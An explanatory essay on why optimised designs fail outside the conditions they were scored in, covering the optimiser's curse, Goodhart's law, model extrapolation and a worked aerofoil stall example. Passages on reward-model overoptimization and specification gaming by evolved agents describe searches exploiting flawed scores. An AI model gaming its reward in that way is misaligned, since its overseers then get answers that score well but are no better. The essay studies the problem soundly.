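# Why Evolved and Learned Designs Fail Outside the Conditions They Were Made In

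## What counts as an extrapolation failure

In automated design, an extrapolation failure occurs when a computer search returns a high-scoring design that then fails, or proves impossible to make, because the search had left the conditions in which the score was valid. Engineers have run into such failures with robots, circuits, lenses and computer programs. The search methods differ considerably, but they all maximise a number that a computer can easily calculate, in place of a result that only building and testing could establish.

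### The search loop

Evolutionary algorithms, one large family of these methods, imitate animal breeding. The program starts with a set of candidates, often random ones. An evaluator, which may be a simulator, a fitted model, a set of tests or a physical measurement, gives each candidate a score. The program keeps the best scorers, copies them with small random changes and sends the copies back to the evaluator, repeating the process for as many rounds as the budget allows. The score is the objective, which the field calls the "fitness function". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The controllers that take the robot furthest become the parents of the next round.

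Most machine learning instead uses gradient descent, which looks very different because it involves no population and no blind guessing. The candidate is a neural network's list of adjustable numbers (its weights), and the evaluator is a loss function, a measure of the error that training is meant to reduce. The program calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

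Evolution by random mutation and selection can act like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple scheme that adds to every weight an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². It keeps the change if the loss U falls. If U rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. Small random changes raise the loss as often as they lower it, but selection rejects some of those that raise it, and rejects more of them where the slope is steep. The weights therefore drift downhill on average, in proportion to the slope. In the limit of small mutations, the scheme is equivalent to noisy gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If it accepts no uphill changes, the average drift still follows the gradient, but with a rescaled step length.

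The equivalence is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, though Whitelam and colleagues also observed it numerically with finite ones. It covers a single network changing in small steps, and they exclude schemes in which populations exchange material or mutations rewire the network. Explaining why designs fail requires only a weaker resemblance, which is that both methods get information about the world only through the evaluator. If the evaluator gives an absurd design a high score, neither method has any other information to reject it with. The true evaluation is the measurement that the evaluator stands in for, such as building the robot and timing it, and it is usually too slow or too expensive to run inside the loop.

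### Training range and extrapolation

A fitted model's training range is the set of inputs and conditions its data came from. A search also has a training range, such as one simulator's version of physics or a particular chip in a particular room. Extrapolation means relying on a model or design outside that range.

With one variable, if the data run from 0 to 10 degrees, 40 degrees lies outside their range. With many variables, the obvious generalisation of that range is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued from theory and experiment that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. By that definition, an image classifier extrapolates almost every time it classifies a new image correctly, so calling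 a case extrapolation no longer distinguishes it from other cases. They also concluded that the definition is a doubtful indicator of how well a model will generalise.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the last internal layer of typical networks, most test points do lie inside the hull of the training points. He also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than membership of the hull did. This suggests treating extrapolation as a matter of degree that depends on how far an input is from the training data. Test points in such studies also tend to come from the same source as the training data, whereas an optimiser (the program that runs the search) will move as far from the data as its limits permit if the score keeps rising.

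### Three types of failure, and a neighbour

The simplest type is evaluator error, in which a design scores well because the evaluator scores it incorrectly. The computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps, using a simple method that accumulated errors when parts moved quickly, and these errors pushed the swimmers forward in a way real physics would not. With a missing constraint, the evaluator scores the design correctly, but nobody ruled out designs that are unusable. One search for lens systems returned a design with a lens over twenty metres thick. With a hidden dependence, the design works but relies on an unnoticed condition that later changes. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for instance, worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

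"Extrapolation" literally describes evaluator error and hidden dependence, but it fits the missing constraint more loosely. The lens formulas may still hold at twenty metres, but the search went outside the range of lenses that the people writing the specification had in mind.

All three differ from a misspecified goal, where the physics is right but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. In the standard example, Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, and scored them on average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also cover ground quickly as it fell, so a more accurate simulator would not have fixed the problem. Sims had to change the scoring by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

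One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine building each design and testing it immediately. The twitching swimmer goes nowhere, and the thick lens never reaches the test. Thompson's circuit passes and keeps working until the room warms up or someone moves it to another chip. The falling tower gets a full score, but it isn't the walking robot its owner wanted.

These categories overlap in places. A missing constraint is easy to rewrite as a penalty in the objective (such as a thousand points off for any lens thicker than ten centimetres), and the same failure then counts as a misspecified goal. Lehman and colleagues group the lens with the falling towers, under misspecified fitness functions. They also include a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that stacked every atom on a single point. That looks like evaluator error if the physicists meant their energy model to cover any arrangement,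 and like a missing constraint if they meant it only for atoms that stay apart. Software tests are even harder to classify, because a test suite is an imperfect measure of whether a program is correct and often also the only written statement of what "correct" means. The labels are mainly useful for choosing a repair. Evaluator error calls for a better evaluator or less trust in the current one, a missing constraint needs to be written down, a hidden dependence calls for varying the conditions, and a misspecified goal calls for a different reward.

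### A worked example: the lift of an aerofoil

A wing provides an example of evaluator error simple enough to check by hand. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the line from the front to the back of the wing's cross-section, or aerofoil. The lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing's area and by ½ρV², where ρ is the air's density and V its speed, so wings of different sizes can be compared. For small angles, thin-aerofoil theory gives a coefficient of 2π times the angle in radians, or about 0.11 per degree. Embry-Riddle's *Aerodynamics of Airfoil Sections*, a textbook chapter, puts the useful limit of this linear relationship at roughly 10 to 12 degrees.

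The same chapter lists measurements for the NACA 0012, a symmetrical aerofoil common in helicopter blades. Suppose an engineer has only the eleven readings from 0 to 10 degrees and fits a least-squares line to them, with a slope of 0.110 per degree. The line typically misses a reading by about 0.01, and at worst by 0.022, so it fits very well by any ordinary check. The engineer then uses an optimiser to find the angle, up to 40 degrees, that gives the most lift. A rising straight line is highest at the far end, so the optimiser returns 40 degrees, with a predicted lift coefficient of 4.41.

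| Angle of attack | Straight line | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10° | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 12° | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 16° | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| 19° | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| 40° | 4.41 | no more than about 1.15 |

A real wing stalls long before that. As the angle grows, the thin layer of air next to the upper surface slows, thickens and finally separates, and the lift drops. Embry-Riddle says this usually begins at 12 to 15 degrees at low speeds, and the NACA 0012 readings peak at 1.45 at 16 degrees. The table's last row comes from a different experiment. *Aerodynamic Characteristics of NACA 0012 Airfoil Section* (Critzos, Heyson and Boswinkle, 1955) describes turning a steel model through every angle in a wind tunnel, and reports a maximum of 1.33 at about 14 degrees and a second, gentler peak of 1.15 at about 45 degrees. The prediction at 40 degrees is therefore nearly four times too high.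 That error is about three hundred times the line's typical error on its own data, and nothing in that data indicated it.

More data would have helped only if the readings went past the bend and the model could fit a curve. Virginia Tech's *Airfoil Data*, an appendix of classic wind-tunnel plots, shows lift on this aerofoil following a straight line to about 16 degrees on a smooth surface at high Reynolds numbers (the Reynolds number combines speed, size and the viscosity of the air). An engineer with readings to 15 degrees from that tunnel would have had 50% more data but no sign of the bend. A straight line refitted to all twenty of the textbook's readings, from 0 to 19 degrees, still rises, so the optimiser still chooses 40 degrees and the model still predicts a lift coefficient of 3.3.

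A parabola fitted to the same twenty readings predicts a peak lift of 1.43 near 19 degrees, where the measured value is 1.27. That answer is mediocre but harmless. The parabola is also badly wrong at 40 degrees, where it predicts a lift of about −0.45, but this error does no damage because it is pessimistic, and an optimiser does not select points that score badly. An optimiser tends to select points where the errors are optimistic, which statisticians study as the optimiser's curse.

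Limiting the angle would have been the easiest fix. With a limit of 10 degrees, the optimiser returns 10 degrees and predicts a lift coefficient of 1.10, against a measured 1.08. However, this limit rules out the extra lift available between 10 and 16 degrees, which is about a third more. Someone also has to know where to set the limit. At 15 degrees, the predicted coefficient is 1.65 and the real one is 1.43.

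A single physical test at 40 degrees would have exposed the error, but to find the right angle the engineer would also have had to be willing to replace the straight-line model. If the engineer just adds the new reading to the original eleven and refits the line, the slope is much flatter but still positive, so the optimiser returns 40 degrees again, now with a prediction of about 1.4.

The true evaluation is also uncertain near stall. NASA's *Effects of Inclination on Lift Interactive*, a teaching page, explains that the stall point is very hard to predict mathematically, so engineers rely on wind tunnels, and that they usually leave the plot blank beyond it because the flow is so unsteady. Wind tunnel results vary too. Virginia Tech reports a peak just under 1.6 at a Reynolds number of six million, compared with the peaks of 1.33 and 1.45, so "about 1.5 near 15 degrees" is a fair but rough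 figure for this wing. Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2D NACA 0012 Airfoil Validation Case*, a page of reference data for testing flow simulators, warns that experiments differ most near stall, where the flow no longer behaves as two-dimensional. Mason (2014), in *Post Stall Aerodynamics*, reports a colleague's suspicion that the tunnel walls may affect readings at very high angles. These uncertainties are too small to justify a prediction of 4.41, but they would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between 14 and 16 degrees.

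The same wing can also illustrate the other problems. Critzos and colleagues glued grit about an eighth of a millimetre across to the edges of their polished model, and its maximum lift fell from 1.33 to 1.07. A design that requires the higher figure therefore has a hidden dependence on a clean surface. If the engineer replaced the straight line with perfect wind-tunnel measurements, the optimiser would return an angle of about 16 degrees, where this aerofoil has more than twice the drag it has at 10 degrees and is close to losing its lift. If the engineer wanted an efficient aircraft, maximising lift would be a misspecified goal, even though every measurement was correct.

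### Kinds of evidence

The aerofoil is a convenient case because anyone can look up the correct answer. For most evolved and learned designs, the evidence is less complete. A theorem can show what follows from its assumptions for any search that meets them, but not whether a particular simulator or data set meets them. A case report shows that a failure is possible and, if the investigators analysed the design, how it happened. It is almost no help in estimating how often such failures happen, because reports are often selected for being striking. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Ordinary successes, such as a robot learning to walk as intended, had little chance of being included.

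Estimating a failure rate requires counting successes as well as failures. Researchers can build a simulated design and measure its performance both in simulation and in the physical world. The difference is called the reality gap, and this method measures it at least for that machine and simulator. Researchers who optimise against a learned model can choose a problem whose true answer they can compute, vary how long the search runs, and see where the predicted and true scores diverge. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the cause of failure, but problems with computable answers tend to be artificial.

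Laboratory tests of machine-designed molecules and materials address real problems. But a laboratory that makes only the model's top-ranked candidates learns how often those candidates work, and nothing about the good designs the model ranked low. Observations of systems in use include conditions that no experimenter planned, but miss failures that nobody noticed. Studies of warning methods can measure how many bad designs a method catches and how many good ones it rejects, provided someone has measured how both actually perform.

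Hidden dependence is a problem for almost all of these. A circuit that works only at a certain temperature will pass every test run at that temperature. The dependence will be exposed only if someone thinks to vary the temperature.

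## Mathematical results on search, model error and prediction beyond the data

We should expect the best-scoring of many candidates to be worse than its score, even if the evaluator is right on average, because a search for the highest score favours lucky errors as well as good designs. This effect has a precise theory, but it is too small to explain the error in the aerofoil example, where the model's mistakes grew as the search moved away from the data. Explaining errors of that kind requires separate results about how scores relate to true values at the extremes and what fitted models predict where they have no data.

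### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the selection effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options such as oil-field plans by their estimated value. Smith and Winkler assumed a fixed list of options and unbiased estimates, meaning that if the analyst could repeat an estimate many times, the average would be close to the true value. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate.

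Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this estimate is too high on average. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

estimate(winner) − value(winner) ≥ estimate(winner) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. The errors don't affect which option is best, so the right-hand expression averages zero. The left-hand expression, which is the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. The proof assumes that the errors are unbiased, but they don't have to be normal or independent.

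To find the size of the effect, suppose that N candidates all have the same true value, and that each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The winner is then just the candidate with the largest error. Let E be the expected size of that error, and let t be any positive number. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(tE) is no more than the average of e^(t × largest error). That in turn is less than the sum of the averages for all N errors, each of which is e^(t²s²/2). So e^(tE) ≤ N·e^(t²s²/2), and taking logarithms gives E ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, which leaves

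E ≤ s√(2 ln N).

For independent normal errors, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 slowly as N grows, so the formula is still noticeably too high at practical values of N.

| Candidates (N) | Expected error of the winner | s√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 s | 1.48 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 2.15 s |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 3.03 s |
| 10,000 | 3.85 s | 4.29 s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 s | 5.26 s |

A population of a thousand designs evolving for a thousand rounds uses a million evaluations, so an error of nearly five standard deviations is ordinary for a large search among equally good designs. The error grows very slowly with the number of candidates, roughly doubling between a hundred and a million.

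Equal true values are the worst case, because then the scores differ only because of error. Smith and Winkler also tried three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 s. Their original paper gave 0.22 s, which still circulates, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction tracing that figure to a mistake in their simulation. With a gap of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 s.

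Correlated errors usually weaken the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, and the decision-maker will choose an option with such a score. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the winner's score is right on average. An evolved population consists largely of slightly altered copies, whose errors are likely to be similar, so a million evaluations may inflate the winner's score only as much as far fewer independent ones would.

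Smith and Winkler also assume that the options are fixed before anyone estimates them, but an evolutionary search chooses what to try next based on earlier scores. This makes the problem worse, because if a design benefits from an error in the simulator, its offspring probably will too, and the search will then concentrate on similar designs. Gradient-based methods can move towards a large error after only a few hundred evaluations. In such cases, the relevant N is closer to the number of distinct designs the search could have reached than to the number it evaluated.

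Running the winner again gives a score free of the curse only if the error is drawn afresh on each run. This works when a simulator randomises a robot's starting position, but a mistake in the simulator's physics will recur.

### How much of the winner's advantage is real

Designs normally differ in quality. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances a and b. The expected true value of a candidate with score M is then M × a/(a + b). When the variances are equal, this is M/2, because value and error have the same distribution and add up to M, so each contributes half on average. Half of the winner's apparent advantage over a typical candidate therefore disappears, on average, when someone builds it.

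With a million candidates, the scores have a standard deviation of √2 × s, so the winner scores about 6.9 s above average. Its true quality is about 3.4 s above average, half of what its score indicates. The truly best design in the set is about 4.9 s above average, so the search still captures about 70% of the available improvement.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that true value and error are independent. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the expected true value approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score threshold as selection gets stricter. They proved this for true values that vary more than errors. When the two vary equally, the symmetry argument again gives one half. They also proved that the correlation between score and true value among the selected designs falls towards zero, even as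 their average true value keeps rising. An engineer who tests only the top few designs may therefore find that their scores hardly predict how they rank in true value, but this alone doesn't mean the search has gone wrong.

The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before comparing candidates. If every score is equally reliable, the same design still wins, but its predicted value is less inflated. The winner can change when reliability varies. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate scores 3 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and another scores 5 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. Their expected true values are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 5 × 1/10 = 0.5, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

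Smith and Winkler showed that choosing by such Bayesian estimates removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of scores. Smith and Winkler used it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, was written by someone who also used it, in an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's. The method works well when the winner belongs to the same population as the other candidates, but the group's average error gives an engineer very little information about a design unlike any in the model's data.

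### Why an accurate model can choose badly

Engineers commonly judge a surrogate model by R², which compares its squared errors with the natural variation in the data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that a model with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still lead to the worst possible choice.

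In their construction, half of the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The model scores every candidate correctly except one worth 0, which it scores at 1.1. In a pool of 10,000, the R² is about 0.9995, but the search picks the candidate with the highest score, so it gets a value of 0 when 1 was available. A search can also choose perfectly when the R² is very low. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the model scores them at 0 and 11, the R² is −199, but the search still picks the better one.

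Ma and Zhao also proved that two models with the same mean squared error can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose one of a hundred candidates is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Model A's score for every candidate is off by 0.2. It scores the good one at 0.8 or more and the others at 0.2 or less, so the search chooses the good one. Model B scores 99 candidates correctly but gives one worthless candidate a 2, so the search chooses that one. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.04.

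The value lost by trusting the model is at most the amount by which it underrates the best candidate plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. R² also includes the errors on all the other candidates. If a fraction p of candidates are badly overrated, the chance that the chosen one is among them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of candidates in the pool. With one bad candidate in a thousand and a pool of a thousand, the chance is 63%. This worst case requires the overrated candidates to outscore all the others. Overrating a candidate does no harm if its score is still too low for it to be chosen.

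Suppose an engineer can tolerate a loss of up to ε. Ma and Zhao proved that the model's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if the model never misorders two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If the model misorders such a pair, its choice from a pool containing only those two candidates is worse than the best by more than ε. Conversely, if the model never misorders such a pair, it scores the best candidate above any that is worse by more than ε, so the search never chooses one of those.

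The aerofoil is an example of this. Up to 16 degrees, lift rises with the angle, so any model that scores steeper angles higher will choose correctly within that range, even if its predictions are ten times too large. The straight line fails because it ranks 40 degrees above 16, although 16 degrees gives more lift.

The condition is strict because it covers every possible pool, so a model that confuses bad designs with slightly worse ones would fail it without causing trouble in practice. Nobody can confirm that a model meets it without knowing the true values, which is why Ma and Zhao went on to design audits of the candidates a model selects. A model can rank designs correctly and still give them inaccurate scores, so an engineer could choose the best available bridge and be badly wrong about the load it will carry.

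### When the score stops tracking the goal

The optimiser's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms. In the one they call regressional, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. Smith and Winkler measured this effect. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable because every imperfect measure has some noise.

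In their extremal case, the search reaches a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. They distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may be insufficient, such as a low-degree polynomial that leaves out terms that were negligible in the original data. Or the regime may change, so that the relationship was correct for the region observed but a different one applies beyond it. In their wind examples, an instrument may read too low above the speed it was built for, and the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

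The aerofoil example shows both. If an engineer has readings only from 0 to 10 degrees, the model is right for that range, but the data give no evidence of the stall, a change of regime that occurs at higher angles. If an engineer fits a straight line to all twenty readings, up to 19 degrees, the data show the bend, but the line cannot represent it.

The error at 40 degrees is about three hundred times the line's typical error, far too large to be due to chance. A search would need roughly 10^19,500 candidates for the largest of their normally distributed errors to reach three hundred standard deviations, since √(2 ln N) would have to equal 300 for N candidates. The real search covered 40 degrees, and it would have made the same mistake if it had compared only two angles, 10 and 40. Shrinking the score would not have helped much, because half of 4.41 is still nearly twice the true lift, and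 the search would still have chosen 40 degrees.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, links the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation. It treats the regressional case as easier because Bayesian methods deal with it, and the extremal case as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt. This seems right, although Bayesian methods could also handle an abrupt change if the engineer's prior allowed for one. When they fail to, it is usually because the prior left that possibility out.

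Manheim and Garrabrant's other categories are adversarial, in which other agents game the measure, and causal, in which acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a chatbot example of the causal kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model trained to judge quality may rely on length, and a search for answers that the model rates highly will then produce longer answers that are no better. A design search can fail in the same way if, say, the stiff parts in its training data all happened to be heavy.

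### Heavy-tailed errors

The slow growth of the optimiser's curse depends on normal errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If that probability is 1/x³, the expected largest error grows as the cube root of the number of candidates. Going from a hundred candidates to a million then multiplies the expected largest error by about 22, whereas with normal errors it would only double. An evaluator can easily produce heavy-tailed errors if it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero.

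*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selection by an imperfect score. The score is V + X, where V is a candidate's true value and X is an independent error, and only candidates that score above a threshold are kept. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the survivors' average true value falls back to that of an unselected candidate. This happens because a very high score is nearly always the result of a very large error, so it is almost no evidence of the design's true value. If X has very light tails, as normal errors do, and V has no upper limit, the survivors' average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

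Many searches stay close to familiar designs as a safeguard. Developers of language models, for instance, penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a search can raise the average score by any amount while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small. It can do so by very occasionally producing an extremely high score. With the 1/x³ tail, giving a total probability of one in ten thousand to scores above a million raises the average by at least 100, at a divergence of about 0.003. For normally distributed scores with a similar spread, a gain of 100 requires a divergence of thousands.

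These theorems concern what a search could do, and Kwa and colleagues did not find that real reward models (the learned evaluators used in training chatbots) were as bad as the theorems allow. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open reward models and found mostly normal-looking distributions. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall as a search optimized harder for reward model scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because their theorems assume independence, which real errors probably violate.

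The result depends heavily on that assumption, as their own counterexample shows. True values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the evaluator is unbiased for every design and has normal errors. But it makes errors only on mediocre designs, those within 1 of the average. At a high enough threshold, nearly every design that passes is a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the survivors' true value as 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre designs need a slightly smaller error to pass, but their conclusion still holds that selection cannot find anything better than a fairly ordinary design, no matter how strict it becomes.

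Selection can also make the true outcome worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of the law and distinguishes it from a weak form, where pushing the measure further is useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example of the strong form in which poor designs tend to have larger errors. As the score rises, the expected true value falls to the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so tail weight isn't a reliable guide once errors and values are linked.

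One defence is to cap the score, which removes the heavy tail but works badly when the real rewards are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### What fitted models predict far from their data

In the extremal case, a surrogate must predict the performance of designs unlike any in its training data. The data cannot determine these predictions, so they depend on the form of the model. An optimiser is very sensitive to this form, because if predicted performance keeps rising beyond the data, the optimiser will search further from the data.

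Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined along straight edges. Because the number of pieces is finite, an input that moves outwards from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a last piece and stays in it, and from there on the prediction follows a straight line.

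*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the slope of a network's predictions approaches its final value at a rate of at least 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. In experiments on ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data, where a straight line fitted them with an R² above 0.99.

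Such networks therefore cannot continue most curves beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues trained them on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and all failed outside the training range. The networks did well on linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant in training, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the networks failed even on linear functions. Missing combinations of inputs cause similar errors. This matters for design data because engineers rarely build the combinations they expect to be bad.

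Networks with units other than ReLUs can extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates well when its units resemble the function it is learning. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. Many recent networks use smooth units such as the GELU, which approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network that diverged on both sides. Units facing in opposite directions within the network would explain this. The ReLU theorem does not automatically apply to smooth units, so each design's behaviour needs checking.

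Classifiers have a related problem, which is that they can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier computes one number for each class and turns these into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. In a ReLU network, each number eventually changes linearly with distance along a straight path away from the data, so the gap between two numbers with different slopes keeps growing. If there are two classes and their numbers grow as 0.10t and 0.05t, where t is distance, the gap is 5 at t = 100 and the classifier is 99.3% confident. At t = 200 it is 99.995% confident, although there is no training data nearby. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

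Their theorem requires that the classes have different linear functions in the outermost pieces, which they consider nearly certain in a normally trained network, and that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, though they found confident errors there too. Design variables such as length or voltage are often bounded as well, but the bounds may be much wider than the range of the data. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not remove these errors. A chemist who searched for the molecule with the highest predicted probability of being active could get a near-certain prediction for a molecule unlike any in the classifier's training data.

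A Gaussian process, by contrast, starts with a prior, meaning an expected value and a range of uncertainty for every input, and adjusts it according to how similar the input is to each data point. With the most common measure of similarity, the adjustment shrinks quickly with distance from the data. Suppose an engineer fits a Gaussian process to the aerofoil readings from 0 to 10 degrees, with a length scale of 5 degrees. The similarity between 40 degrees and the nearest reading is e^(−(30/5)²/2), or about 0.00000002. The prediction at 40 degrees is therefore the prior value, which might be the average lift of about 0.55, and the stated uncertainty is as wide as it was before the model had any data.

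This protects a search only if the prior is sensible. If every training design scored below the prior value, the model will rate every unfamiliar design above every familiar one. The protection also depends on the similarity measure, because a Gaussian process with a linear one extrapolates in a straight line. Some search methods add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration of unfamiliar regions. This is sensible when the next step is a real measurement, but dangerous when nobody will check the result before using it.

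Decision trees split the inputs at thresholds and predict the average of the training outputs in each region. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so the prediction stays constant however far the input moves beyond the data. A tree fitted to the same aerofoil readings might predict 1.08 at 40 degrees, close to the measured lift, but only by luck. It would predict the same lift at 90 degrees, where the air hits the wing flat on. A single tree, or a random forest that averages many trees, never predicts more than the highest value in its training data. This limits how much it can overestimate, but also prevents it from predicting a real improvement on that value.

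| Model | Prediction far from the data | Where an optimiser tends to go |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Continues at the same slope | The limit of the allowed range |
| ReLU network | A straight line in each direction | The limit, if any direction slopes upwards |
| Gaussian process with local similarity | Returns to the prior value | Near the best data, unless the prior value is higher |
| Decision tree or random forest | Stays constant | Anywhere in the highest compartment |

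Each of these models is right under some conditions. A straight line is the best choice if the true relationship is linear, and a constant is best if the effect has levelled off. Choosing among them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that wings stall.

### Extrapolation in many dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues argued that prediction in high dimensions always counts as extrapolation, which might suggest that these results count against every large model. A simple calculation shows why their claim is plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 training points and one new point from the same source. On any one variable, the new point is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 points, so the chance that it is the highest or lowest is 2/1,001. With 1,000 independent variables, the chance that it stays within the training range on all of them is (999/1,001)^1,000, or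 about 14%. The convex hull of the training data is much smaller than the box defined by these ranges, so the new point is even less likely to fall inside it.

But being just outside the range on one variable out of a thousand is hardly a reason to distrust a prediction, which is why Bonnasse-Gahot preferred a definition based on closeness to the data. Xu and colleagues use a third definition, under which a model extrapolates only when an input lies outside the region the training data could have come from. A wing at 40 degrees counts as extrapolation if the experimenter never went above 10, but a new photograph from the same camera doesn't, however many dimensions it has.

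This third definition is the most useful for a design search, although applying it requires knowing how the data were collected. The calculation above does not describe an optimiser, because an optimiser chooses its own points. High dimensions affect the search mainly by providing more directions in which to move away from the data, and the search can fail if the model is too optimistic in just one of them.

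### Highly optimised tolerance

All of these results concern evaluator error. In the late 1990s, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied something closer to hidden dependence, under the name "highly optimised tolerance". They argued that when resources are limited, tuning a system to withstand expected disturbances tends to leave it fragile to unexpected ones.

Their best-known example is a model forest on a grid. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer tries to maximize the average number of surviving trees, and can leave gaps as firebreaks, though this leaves less room for trees. The best layout has many small compartments where sparks are common and a few very large ones where they are rare. It loses few trees to the usual fires, but if the pattern of sparks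 changes, or one firebreak has a flaw, a fire can burn a large part of the forest.

A smaller calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a fixed budget is split between protecting two regions, with 99% of disturbances in the first and 1% in the second. If each disturbance causes a loss of 1/r, where r is the share of the budget spent on the region where it occurs, the average loss is 0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂. This is smallest when each region's share of the budget is proportional to the square root of its share of disturbances, so about 91% of the budget goes to the first region.

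| Way of dividing the budget | Share for first region | Average loss as expected | Average loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest average loss | 91% | 1.20 | 10.85 |
| Lowest average squared loss | 82% | 1.26 | 5.58 |

Compared with equal shares, optimising cuts the average loss by 40% under the expected conditions but makes it more than five times worse if the disturbances move. The last row comes from minimising the average squared loss, which penalises rare disasters more heavily. Its average loss is 5% above the optimum in normal conditions, but roughly half that of the optimised design after the disturbances move. The fragility therefore depends partly on the objective the designer chooses, and a modest extra penalty on large losses can remove much of it with only a small increase in normal losses.

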